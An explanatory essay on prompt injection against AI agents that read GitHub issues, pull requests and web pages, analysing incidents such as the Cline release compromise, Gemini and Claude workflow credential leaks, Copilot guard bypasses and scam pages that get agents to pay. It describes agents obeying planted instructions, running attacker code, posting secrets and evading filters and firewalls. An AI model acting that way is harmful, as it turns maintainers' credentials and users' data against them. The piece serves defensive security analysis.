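# Prompt injection in agents that read public content, and how scripted pipelines limit it

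## How text written by strangers can direct an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a system that reads text and produces more text. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, its operator's instructions. If the model can only write text back, the damage may be limited to a misleading summary. But developers now routinely connect models to tools that run commands, edit files and call other services, and an attacker who steers the model can use those tools too.

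Software projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, are a good place to study the problem because strangers can post text on them. Maintainers use models to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and draft fixes, all of which require the model to read what a stranger wrote.

### The agent loop

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, as the program runs. The programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), is that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

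*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message or a request to call a tool, such as one that reads a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one unless the program has compacted a long conversation, so a web page that the agent fetched in round two can still be part of the input in round twenty.

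To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Other code carries out the operation and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, so the model itself executes nothing. In principle, code could always block a request before it is carried out. For most tools, the code that runs the tool belongs to the developer, but for a few, including web search, Anthropic's servers run it and return the output to the model. Several searches can therefore run before the developer's application receives anything.

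### What strangers can write on GitHub

A repository holds a project's files and their history. An issue is a post attached to a repository, with a title and a body, in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can open an issue there if the repository has issues switched on. For a public repository, that means almost anyone with an account.

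A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Outsiders usually start from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. They can change the copy without permission from the original project and then propose the changes back. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, this arrangement is popular in open source because it reduces friction for new contributors. It also means that a stranger writes the title, the description and every changed line that a reviewing model will read.

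Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to block this route by limiting new issues to collaborators with write access. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) notes that the same setting already existed for pull requests. But a project that uses it stops receiving bug reports from most of its users, so few public projects seem likely to keep it on permanently.

The automation comes from GitHub Actions, a service that runs workflows. A workflow is a process that starts when an event occurs in the repository, such as someone opening an issue or pull request. Each workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps. A step runs either a shell script or a packaged, reusable extension called an "action". Jobs run on a machine called a runner. A stranger can therefore choose when to start the maintainers' automation and what input it receives. Attackers used an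 issue title to compromise the coding tool Cline.

Workflows need credentials to do useful work, and a credential available to a running workflow is called a secret. GitHub automatically creates one, the GITHUB_TOKEN, at the start of every job. It lets the job act only on the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts at most six hours. Maintainers often add other secrets, such as a key for a model provider's API or a token for publishing packages. These can give access to systems outside the repository and may stay valid for months.

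### The missing boundary between instruction and data

Suppose a workflow asks a model to sort new issues. The maintainers wrote the instruction, and a stranger wrote the issue. The two are easy to tell apart in the program's source code, where the instruction is a fixed string and the issue is a variable, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens.

Providers label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, as Bolin describes it, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The model learns in training to respect this ranking, but nothing in the system enforces it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this lack of enforcement to the architecture. A conventional model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and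 the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in a document the operator wants summarised. The model has to infer from context where the word came from.

A model seems to infer the role of a piece of text largely from how the text sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so the classifiers could only learn the effect of the labels. The researchers then tested them on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The classifiers identified those passages as reasoning with 85% probability when the labels were correct, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole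 conversation was relabelled as user text. In the last case, they gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

That is one conversation on one fairly small model, but the paper reports the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. An agent can treat a sentence in a web page as a user's request if it reads like one, however the program labeled the page.

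### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Web developers face a similar problem called SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a developer carelessly builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type SQL into a name field and the database will execute it. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's input separately as a value. The database engine then never treats the input as part of the command, whatever it contains.

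The name "prompt injection" comes from this older flaw. Willison, who coined the term, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he chose it because both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues against equating the two attacks. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, accepts that they look alike. He gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to approve it. The candidate's data becomes an instruction, as in SQL injection. Parameterised queries can enforce the distinction in a database because instructions are things the engine does, while data is what it stores or uses in a query. A language model has no such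 distinction, since inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Filters that look for attacks, training that ranks instructions above data, and markers around untrusted passages all try to add one. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older idea from security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit the harm it can do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use a model.

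David C and Willison agree about the cause but disagree about what the name "prompt injection" leads an engineer to expect. David C seems right about this, because someone who learned security on databases will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and may believe a vendor who claims to offer one.

Zverev and colleagues tried to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. Their method, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that "delete" in a document enters the model as a different list of numbers from "delete" in an instruction. They tested it on six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with no safety training or training against attacks. The average share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections, and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. Because the models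 were small and had no safety training, the absolute rates are weak evidence about current products. The remaining failures are more informative, because they show that reliably marking tokens as data doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them as data. The model still learns how to use that mark from examples, whereas a database engine follows fixed rules.

Better labelling would not remove a further difficulty, which is that a bug report, unlike a surname in a database field, is a request. The reporter wants a fix and often lists steps to follow, and the maintainers want the agent to take those steps seriously, up to a limit they have probably never written down. Willison makes the general point that these models are useful precisely because they follow instructions found in content.

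### Direct and indirect injection

In the first attacks, known as direct injection, the attacker typed the input to the model. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, abandon its developer's task (which the paper named goal hijacking) or reveal the developer's hidden instructions (prompt leaking).

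Three months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone other than the user places instructions in outside text, meaning any text that someone without authority over the system can write and the system will read. The attacker needs no access to the application, only to something it is likely to fetch. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, including text that a human visitor could not see. They also described instructions planted in public code that a code-completion tool reads, instructions sent by email, and a short first injection that makes the model fetch a longer one. They argued that processing retrieved text comes close to running arbitrary code.

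For someone assessing an automation, direct and indirect prompt injection differ mostly in whose access the attacker uses. A direct attacker has only the access their own session already gave them, while an indirect attacker uses someone else's. An attack through a workflow that passes new issues to a model is indirect, even if the stranger's post is the only new text in the prompt, because the model acts with the maintainers' credentials.

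Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing content that embarrasses its vendor. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the vendor's problem.

### What an attacker needs

Willison's best-known contribution is a test for when an agent can leak data. He lists three conditions, the "lethal trifecta":

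- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker may have written;
- it can communicate with the outside in some way that could carry the data off.

Each of these is an ordinary feature, and people combine them without noticing. The third is especially easy to overlook, since loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough to send data out. Willison's example from GitHub is a connector that let an agent read public issues that anyone could file, read the same user's private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private contents. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison notes that when researchers reported such holes in commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way data could be sent out.

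The test covers only theft. An attacker can also do damage by changing things, which requires only that outside text reach the model and that the model have the power to make changes. An agent that holds no private data and cannot reach the wider internet may still be able to close valid bug reports, approve a bad change or alter code that other people will install. David C suggests estimating the risk by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

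### Scripted steps, model steps and pipelines

Plenty of automation on GitHub involves no model. One of GitHub's example workflows adds a label whenever someone opens an issue, and a developer can build it in more than one way.

A scripted step runs ordinary code that fixes its possible actions and calls no language model. For example, a script might put the label "needs-triage" on every new issue, or add the label "windows" when the reporter picks Windows from a menu in the issue form. The input can only select among outcomes that the programmer wrote in advance.

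In a model step, a language model reads input and produces output, with or without tools. For example, a model reads the title and body of an issue and answers "bug", "question" or "feature request". Without tools, this step is not an agent, but it becomes one if the developer lets the model search the code, look up related issues and apply the label itself, working in a loop until it is done.

A deterministic pipeline runs only scripted steps, in an order fixed in advance by its code. When an issue arrives, the first script adds the label "needs-triage", the second checks whether the reporter filled in a version number, and the third posts a prewritten comment if the field is empty. Different issues can produce different results, but no issue can add a script or change the order.

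Many workflows combine scripted steps with steps that call a model. For example, one script collects the issue, a model proposes a label, and another script applies the label if it is on an approved list. GitHub's terminology doesn't show which kind a given step is, since a shell script can also call a model. Anyone assessing a workflow therefore has to read each step.

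## Attacks through issues and pull requests

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers install in an editor or run from the command line. By early 2026 its makers had announced five million installs. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorized version of the command-line tool under Cline's name. The break-in probably started with the title of an issue. The researcher who found the weakness and the company behind Cline both published detailed accounts.

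### From an issue title to a software release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that gave every new issue to Anthropic's model Claude for a first response. They built it with Claude Code Action, Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions. By default, the action runs only when the person who triggers it has write access to the repository. Most people who report bugs don't have that access, so the maintainers opened the workflow to every GitHub user. They also gave the agent a shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages.

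The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), describes a title that looked like an error message and told the model to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

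An attacker who got this far could run code on a temporary machine that held little worth stealing. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code. The machine's only other credential was the Anthropic API key. The valuable tokens belonged to a separate workflow, which published a nightly build of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC.

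The two workflows shared a cache, a store of files that saves jobs from downloading the same dependencies every time. Any workflow on a repository's default branch can read and write to the cache, even if none of its steps mention caching. Nobody can overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub evicts old entries when the cache grows too large. An attacker could therefore fill the cache until the genuine files were evicted, then save altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would then restore the altered files and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the publishing tokens. Until November 2025, GitHub evicted entries only once a day, which Khan notes made replacing them much harder.

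Someone holding those tokens could publish more than nightly builds. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue tokens that work for any of a publisher's extensions. The package registry npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and stable versions of its command-line tool as the same package. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but this protected only the production workflow, and someone with the token could publish without using any workflow.

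Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. He tried three more times to reach Cline, received only a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the triage workflow and begun replacing its credentials. It also stopped using the cache in workflows that held publishing credentials. But while replacing the npm token, someone at Cline deleted the wrong one. The company checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens for the organisation, but the exposed token still worked.

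The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they held valid Cline credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and on 11 February Cline told him it had revoked every previously issued token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

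The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That is reasonable for the damage done, since OpenClaw isn't malware and the added script didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But the rating doesn't reflect the harm the intruder could have done. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the same script could have installed a program that steals credentials.

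### Evidence about the intruder

Khan demonstrated only the prompt injection, and he did so only on his copy of Cline's repository. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), he stresses that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. He inferred the route through the cache from Cline's workflow files and from his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had written to demonstrate such attacks and had used successfully on other projects.

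Cline confirmed the workflow's settings, the shared cache and the failure to revoke the token. Its account of the cache attack describes what an attacker could do, but doesn't identify who stole the token or establish when. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

Most of what is known about the intruder comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, by the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026). He searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. An account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation had forked Cline's repository and opened the issue twelve minutes later. About five minutes after that, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

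The original title closely followed the text of Khan's tests. Khan had run them in a public repository, and the test issues had been there since 2 January. Bargury thinks the intruder probably found the attack by watching Khan's public activity while Khan was still waiting for Cline to answer.

Khan also found evidence in the logs that Cline's nightly release workflow failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract. These signs of a poisoned cache appeared within days of the malicious issue, so the issue probably led to the theft. But Bargury couldn't recover the script that the issue would have made the agent run, and the public record doesn't directly connect the account to the npm release.

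Bargury is nevertheless highly confident that the same actor was behind both, and he thinks it was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. He points to the harmless payload and the account's previous target, a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for vulnerabilities. This seems plausible, but almost three weeks passed between the issue and the release, and the thief could have given the token to someone else in that time.

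### Which links needed a model

The table lists the conditions in the chain that had to hold for the 17 February release, assuming the token was stolen through the triage workflow.

| Link | What it depended on | A change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Workflow configuration | Keep the default requirement of write access |
| The agent obeyed an instruction in an issue title | The model | Sort issues with a script |
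| Obeying the instruction ran the attacker's code | The model's choice of action, and a configuration that gave it a shell | Remove the shell and the tools that write files |
| The triage job could alter files that the release job used | GitHub's cache rules and workflow configuration | Build releases without the cache |
| Nightly tokens could publish production versions | Publishing configuration | Use a separate publisher and package for nightly builds |
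| The exposed npm token still worked on 17 February | A mistake in revoking it | Test the old token after revoking it |

The model mattered in only two of the six links. Once the attacker's code was running, the rest of the attack would have worked the same way even if a badly written script had let the code in. Khan similarly says that the individual techniques were already familiar. The agent made it easier to get in, because an attacker needed only to write a persuasive sentence, where previously they would have had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or find a flaw in how the workflow handled outside code. Cline now describes its configuration as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

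The best single change, which Khan recommended, would have been to remove the shell and file-writing tools from the triage agent. This would have stopped the attack before any outside code ran. It would have had little effect on triage, since an agent can suggest a label without installing software. Keeping the cache out of the release workflow would have protected the publishing tokens, but an attacker could still have taken the Anthropic API key.

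Replacing the model with a script would have prevented the prompt injection. But Cline would have lost the part of triage that requires understanding what a reporter wrote, and the script would still have had to handle untrusted text safely. Bargury found that in the attack on New Relic's test repository, the same account hid a command in a branch name, and a workflow with no model pasted the name into a shell.

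By 9 February, changes to the triage workflow could not help because the token had probably already been stolen. Only revoking it properly would have prevented the release. Cline now tests old credentials to confirm that they have stopped working. It has also stopped keeping a long-lived npm token. Instead, npm verifies the release workflow's identity each time it publishes. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that maintainers who make this switch should also disable publishing with traditional tokens.

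### Leaks through a short list of tools

Even without a shell, Cline's agent could have done some harm. In December 2025, the month Cline added its workflow, the security firm Aikido published an attack on an agent with far fewer tools. Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how Google used its Gemini model to sort issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on an issue. But it had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to the repository.

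Aikido made a private copy of the repository, added test credentials and filed a bug report that ended with instructions presented as part of the agent's own configuration. The model followed the instructions and wrote the API key and the GitHub token into the text of the issue. In a public repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido reporting the problem.

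Google's workflow first stored the title and body in environment variables, which are named values that a program can read, so that the shell couldn't mistake the text for a command. This is a good defence against ordinary command injection, but it didn't prevent prompt injection because the workflow then put the same text into the prompt.

Daelman also warned about the Claude Code Action setting that Cline later used, which lets people without write access start the agent. In Aikido's tests, anyone who could trigger such a workflow could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow left the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. Keeping the issue title out of Cline's prompt would therefore probably not have been enough to protect it.

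Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but only some of the workflows it found had a confirmed route to an attack. Aikido sells a scanner for the pattern, so its estimate of how common the problem is deserves some caution, though the Gemini test doesn't depend on that estimate.

### Guards around a powerful agent

Daelman listed agents and tools from four vendors as exposed to the pattern, but he described a complete attack only on Gemini CLI. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published working attacks on three vendors' agents. He developed two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan calls the method "Comment and Control" in his post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces. The attacker sends instructions and collects the stolen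 credentials through GitHub, without running a server.

Guan's first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws. He put instructions in the title of a pull request. The action gave the agent every secret in the workflow's environment and set no limits on its tools. In his test repository, the agent ran the commands in the title and posted the Anthropic API key and the GitHub token in a public comment, as if they were a security finding.

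Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used to list running processes and expanded its security documentation, but said that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that other commands can read the same information. He didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but the agent still had far more tools than a reviewer needs. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, so a stranger can use this route only where the maintainers have made an exception.

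The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which other projects can use in their workflows. The researchers placed instructions in an issue's title and comments, and the agent posted its API key in a comment. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the system prompt without changing the agent's tools.

The third was GitHub's Copilot agent, which opens a pull request with a solution when someone assigns it an issue. The attack required a maintainer to assign the issue, but Guan hid the instructions in a part of it that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer saw only a harmless request.

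GitHub had surrounded this agent with three guards. A filter removed sensitive values from the shell, a scanner looked for credentials in the agent's changes, and a firewall restricted its network connections. Guan got past all of them:

- The filter covered the agent's shell, but other processes on the same machine still held the credentials and the shell could inspect them.
- The scanner recognised credentials only in their usual form.
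- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there.

The agent put four credentials into a file in its pull request. GitHub first closed Guan's report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. He replied with evidence from the agent's own code, and GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to reduce.

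Guan argues that blocking individual commands can't keep up with attackers, and that developers should instead allow only the tools, secrets and network connections an agent needs. He is right about blocking, but a short list of tools isn't safe by itself. In the earlier Gemini attack, the agent had four commands, and one could publish a secret. Developers need to choose the secrets at least as carefully as the tools.

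### Checking who started the workflow

The write-access check that Cline turned off is meant to keep strangers from starting Claude Code Action's agent, but the check itself had a flaw. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, explains that the action accepted any GitHub App, an automated account that a developer can register, without looking at its permissions. An app can open an issue in any public repository, even one that has never installed it, but the action's developers seem to have assumed that only a repository's administrators could bring one in. An attacker could therefore register an app and use it to send the agent an issue that the action treated as trusted.

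This first failure was a mistake in a few lines of ordinary code and did not involve the model. It mattered because, by default, the action works with a token that can write to a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. A malicious issue could make Claude reveal the credentials that the action uses to obtain this token, and the attacker could then use them to request a token. RyotaK used the flaw to create a test commit.

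Anthropic ran a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository. An attacker could have changed the action's code there and reached every project that depended on it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

RyotaK then reported a more common problem. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues used the same setting as Cline's, which let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied the workflow. The documentation called the setting risky but suggested that it was acceptable for jobs such as labelling, where the agent could write only to issues. RyotaK disagreed, because the agent also held an API key and the action published a summary of each run, which an attacker could use to extract the GitHub token. With that token, the attacker could edit an issue written by a trusted person before a second,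 more powerful workflow read it.

Anthropic responded over several months by switching off the public summary by default, making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started, and removing secrets from the environment of programs that Claude launches. RyotaK received $3,800 and a further $1,000 for finding ways around some of the fixes. He still advises against opening the action to strangers, and says he has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Microsoft (2026) separately found that the same action could expose a workflow's secrets when processing untrusted GitHub content.

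### An agent with its user's own access

In the oldest of these cases, from May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs attacked an agent running on a user's own computer rather than in a workflow. The agent reached GitHub through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. It had the user's access, so it could read private repositories as well as public ones.

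*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an attacker posted an issue in a public repository requesting more information about the project's author. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues, Claude read the user's private repositories and opened a public pull request with what it found, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The accounts and details were made up for the test. The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which normally prompts the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant says that many people choose to allow every call and stop watching.

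Invariant concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, since every tool had worked as designed. It proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that product. The rule would have stopped this leak even though the model followed the malicious instructions. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he didn't know the best fix. He had expected trouble when people combined several MCP servers, but GitHub's server alone provided all three parts of his lethal trifecta.

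In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the tool calls that agents make in public repositories and blocking any that contain credentials (GitHub, 2025). It acknowledged that other kinds of data could still leak, so the scan wouldn't stop an agent from revealing a salary or the name of a private project. In December, GitHub started removing invisible text from issues and pull requests before the model sees them (GitHub, 2025). This helps against hidden instructions, but it wouldn't have removed the ones in Invariant's demonstration, which were written in visible English.

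The December update also introduced a lockdown mode. In public repositories, this mode shows the agent only what people with push access have written, which would have blocked Invariant's attack. But users have to turn it on, and the agent can then no longer read bug reports from strangers. It also protects only this server. In *GitLost*, Levi (2026) later used a public issue to extract data from private repositories through a different GitHub product.

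## Attacks through web pages

Someone who runs a website controls the whole page, including text that visitors never see, whereas a stranger who posts on GitHub can fill only the fields that GitHub provides. Agents read web pages to look up documentation, compare products and fill in forms. Cline's triage agent also had a tool for fetching them.

Reports about web attacks often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that live pages contain planted instructions, that models obey them in tests, and that people lose money or data as a result. In 2026 researchers found thousands of planted instructions and saw some models follow them, but the main studies identified no victims.

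### How a page reaches the model

A web page arrives as HTML, a file that contains the page's words along with tags that mark headings, links and images. Style rules, written in a language called CSS, set the colour, size and position of each part and can also hide it. A browser applies these rules before it displays the page, but an agent may pass the model something quite different from what a person would see on the screen.

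Developers commonly give the model one of four versions of a page. Raw HTML is the file as the server sent it. Extracted text is what remains after a program strips out the tags. The accessibility tree is an outline of headings, links, buttons and text that browsers build for screen readers. A screenshot is an image of the page. The table shows which versions usually carry an instruction to the model, depending on where the attacker put it.

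| Place of the instruction | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment in the HTML | Yes | No | No | No |
| A block that CSS switches off | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The text description of an image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary visible paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Extracted text can carry a lot of hidden material, even though it looks like the cleanest version of a web page. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections in which he planted six instructions for AI assistants. The extraction programs he tried kept the words and ignored the style rules, so four of the six reached the model looking like any other text on the page. A person would have seen a subscription price of £52, while the model received that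 price and, further down, an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

Saxton asked his home system of agents the question by three different routes. Each time he got the correct price and a warning about the four instructions, and he checked afterwards that the agents had done nothing else. That is a good result from one page and three runs, but he doesn't rely on it, because the model's refusal is "a behaviour, not a control".

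A screenshot removes most hidden text, though perhaps not all of it. Researchers at the browser company Brave reported in 2025 that screenshots could carry instructions people couldn't see. Websites can also now offer tools directly to visiting agents through a system called WebMCP. Google's Chrome team has warned that attackers could manipulate agents through these tools (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

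### Planted instructions on the public web

The best count so far comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), first released in April. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This portion contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions.

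They then had to discard false matches, since a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and inspected examples by hand. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for an AI system. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Google ran a similar scan and also got false matches from research papers, blog posts and security articles.

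The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or inside images. A server can also send a hostile page only to visitors it identifies as AI agents.

To collect more examples, Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections, and only 13 of them tried to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions. The other aims were far more common, and one injection could have several:

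- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by demanding nonsense such as a list of random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop it reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word.
- 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate.

Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and visitors' comments accounted for 2%. Many of the injections are aimed at scrapers, the programs that copy publishers' content. These injections can also affect agents doing legitimate work. A person who asks for a summary may get random numbers because a site owner wanted to disrupt a scraper.

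About 70% of the injections were in parts of a server's response that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers. The researchers also checked the injections in ordinary page elements that were still online, and found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. They counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1 as hidden. This is a common accessibility threshold, and plenty of readable grey text falls below it.

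### Whether the instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models web pages containing 100 different injections and asked for a summary of each page. Every model received every page in four forms: extracted text, HTML, the full server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the browser-rendered page. The models followed the planted instruction in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs.

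The form of the page strongly affected how often models followed injected instructions. They did so in 3.9% of runs on extracted text (8% for the smallest models), 1.1% on both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% on full responses. The researchers' explanation is that markup gives the model clues that someone hid the text, while extraction turns it into an ordinary sentence.

This seems right, but the figures exaggerate the benefit of raw pages. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs failed, largely because the page was too long for the model, and the model can't follow an injection in a run that produces no summary. The rate for extracted text may also be too low, because extraction removes headers and comments, so any sampled injection there would never have reached the model.

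Some models warned about the injection, but in six runs a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

None of these models had tools, so the experiment measured only whether planted text could change a summary, not whether an agent would spend money or send a file. Most of the instructions were fixed sentences that nobody had tuned against a particular model, and a determined attacker would do better.

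### Pages that ask agents to pay

Agents don't visit pages at random, so the figure of eight pages in a million can understate their exposure. An attacker can design a page to appear in agents' search results. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two live campaigns that worked this way.

One site posed as documentation for a fake Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms about installation errors, so that a developer, or an agent helping one, might find it while looking for a fix. In text positioned off the screen, the operator claimed that the error came from a missing licence, which the agent could buy for $3 by card or a similar sum in the cryptocurrency ether. The operator repeated the offer in JSON-LD, structured data meant for search engines, which Zscaler thinks some agents may trust more than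 ordinary text. A buyer who paid in ether received a made-up key. Human visitors could see the payment options too, so the page was also an ordinary scam.

Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

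SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so no agent is confirmed to have paid. The wallet wouldn't show card payments, though, and some victims may have gone unnoticed. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media he suspects the attacker chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

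Zscaler still describes its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact", although they came from tests. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database, goes further and attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns. Incident counts based on summaries like this will wrongly include tests as thefts.

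The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they trusted. When the real DeBank site was among the pages, none chose the fake. When the real site was missing, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake when it was the only page supplied. A developer who knows which site an agent needs can therefore remove much of this risk by supplying the correct address.

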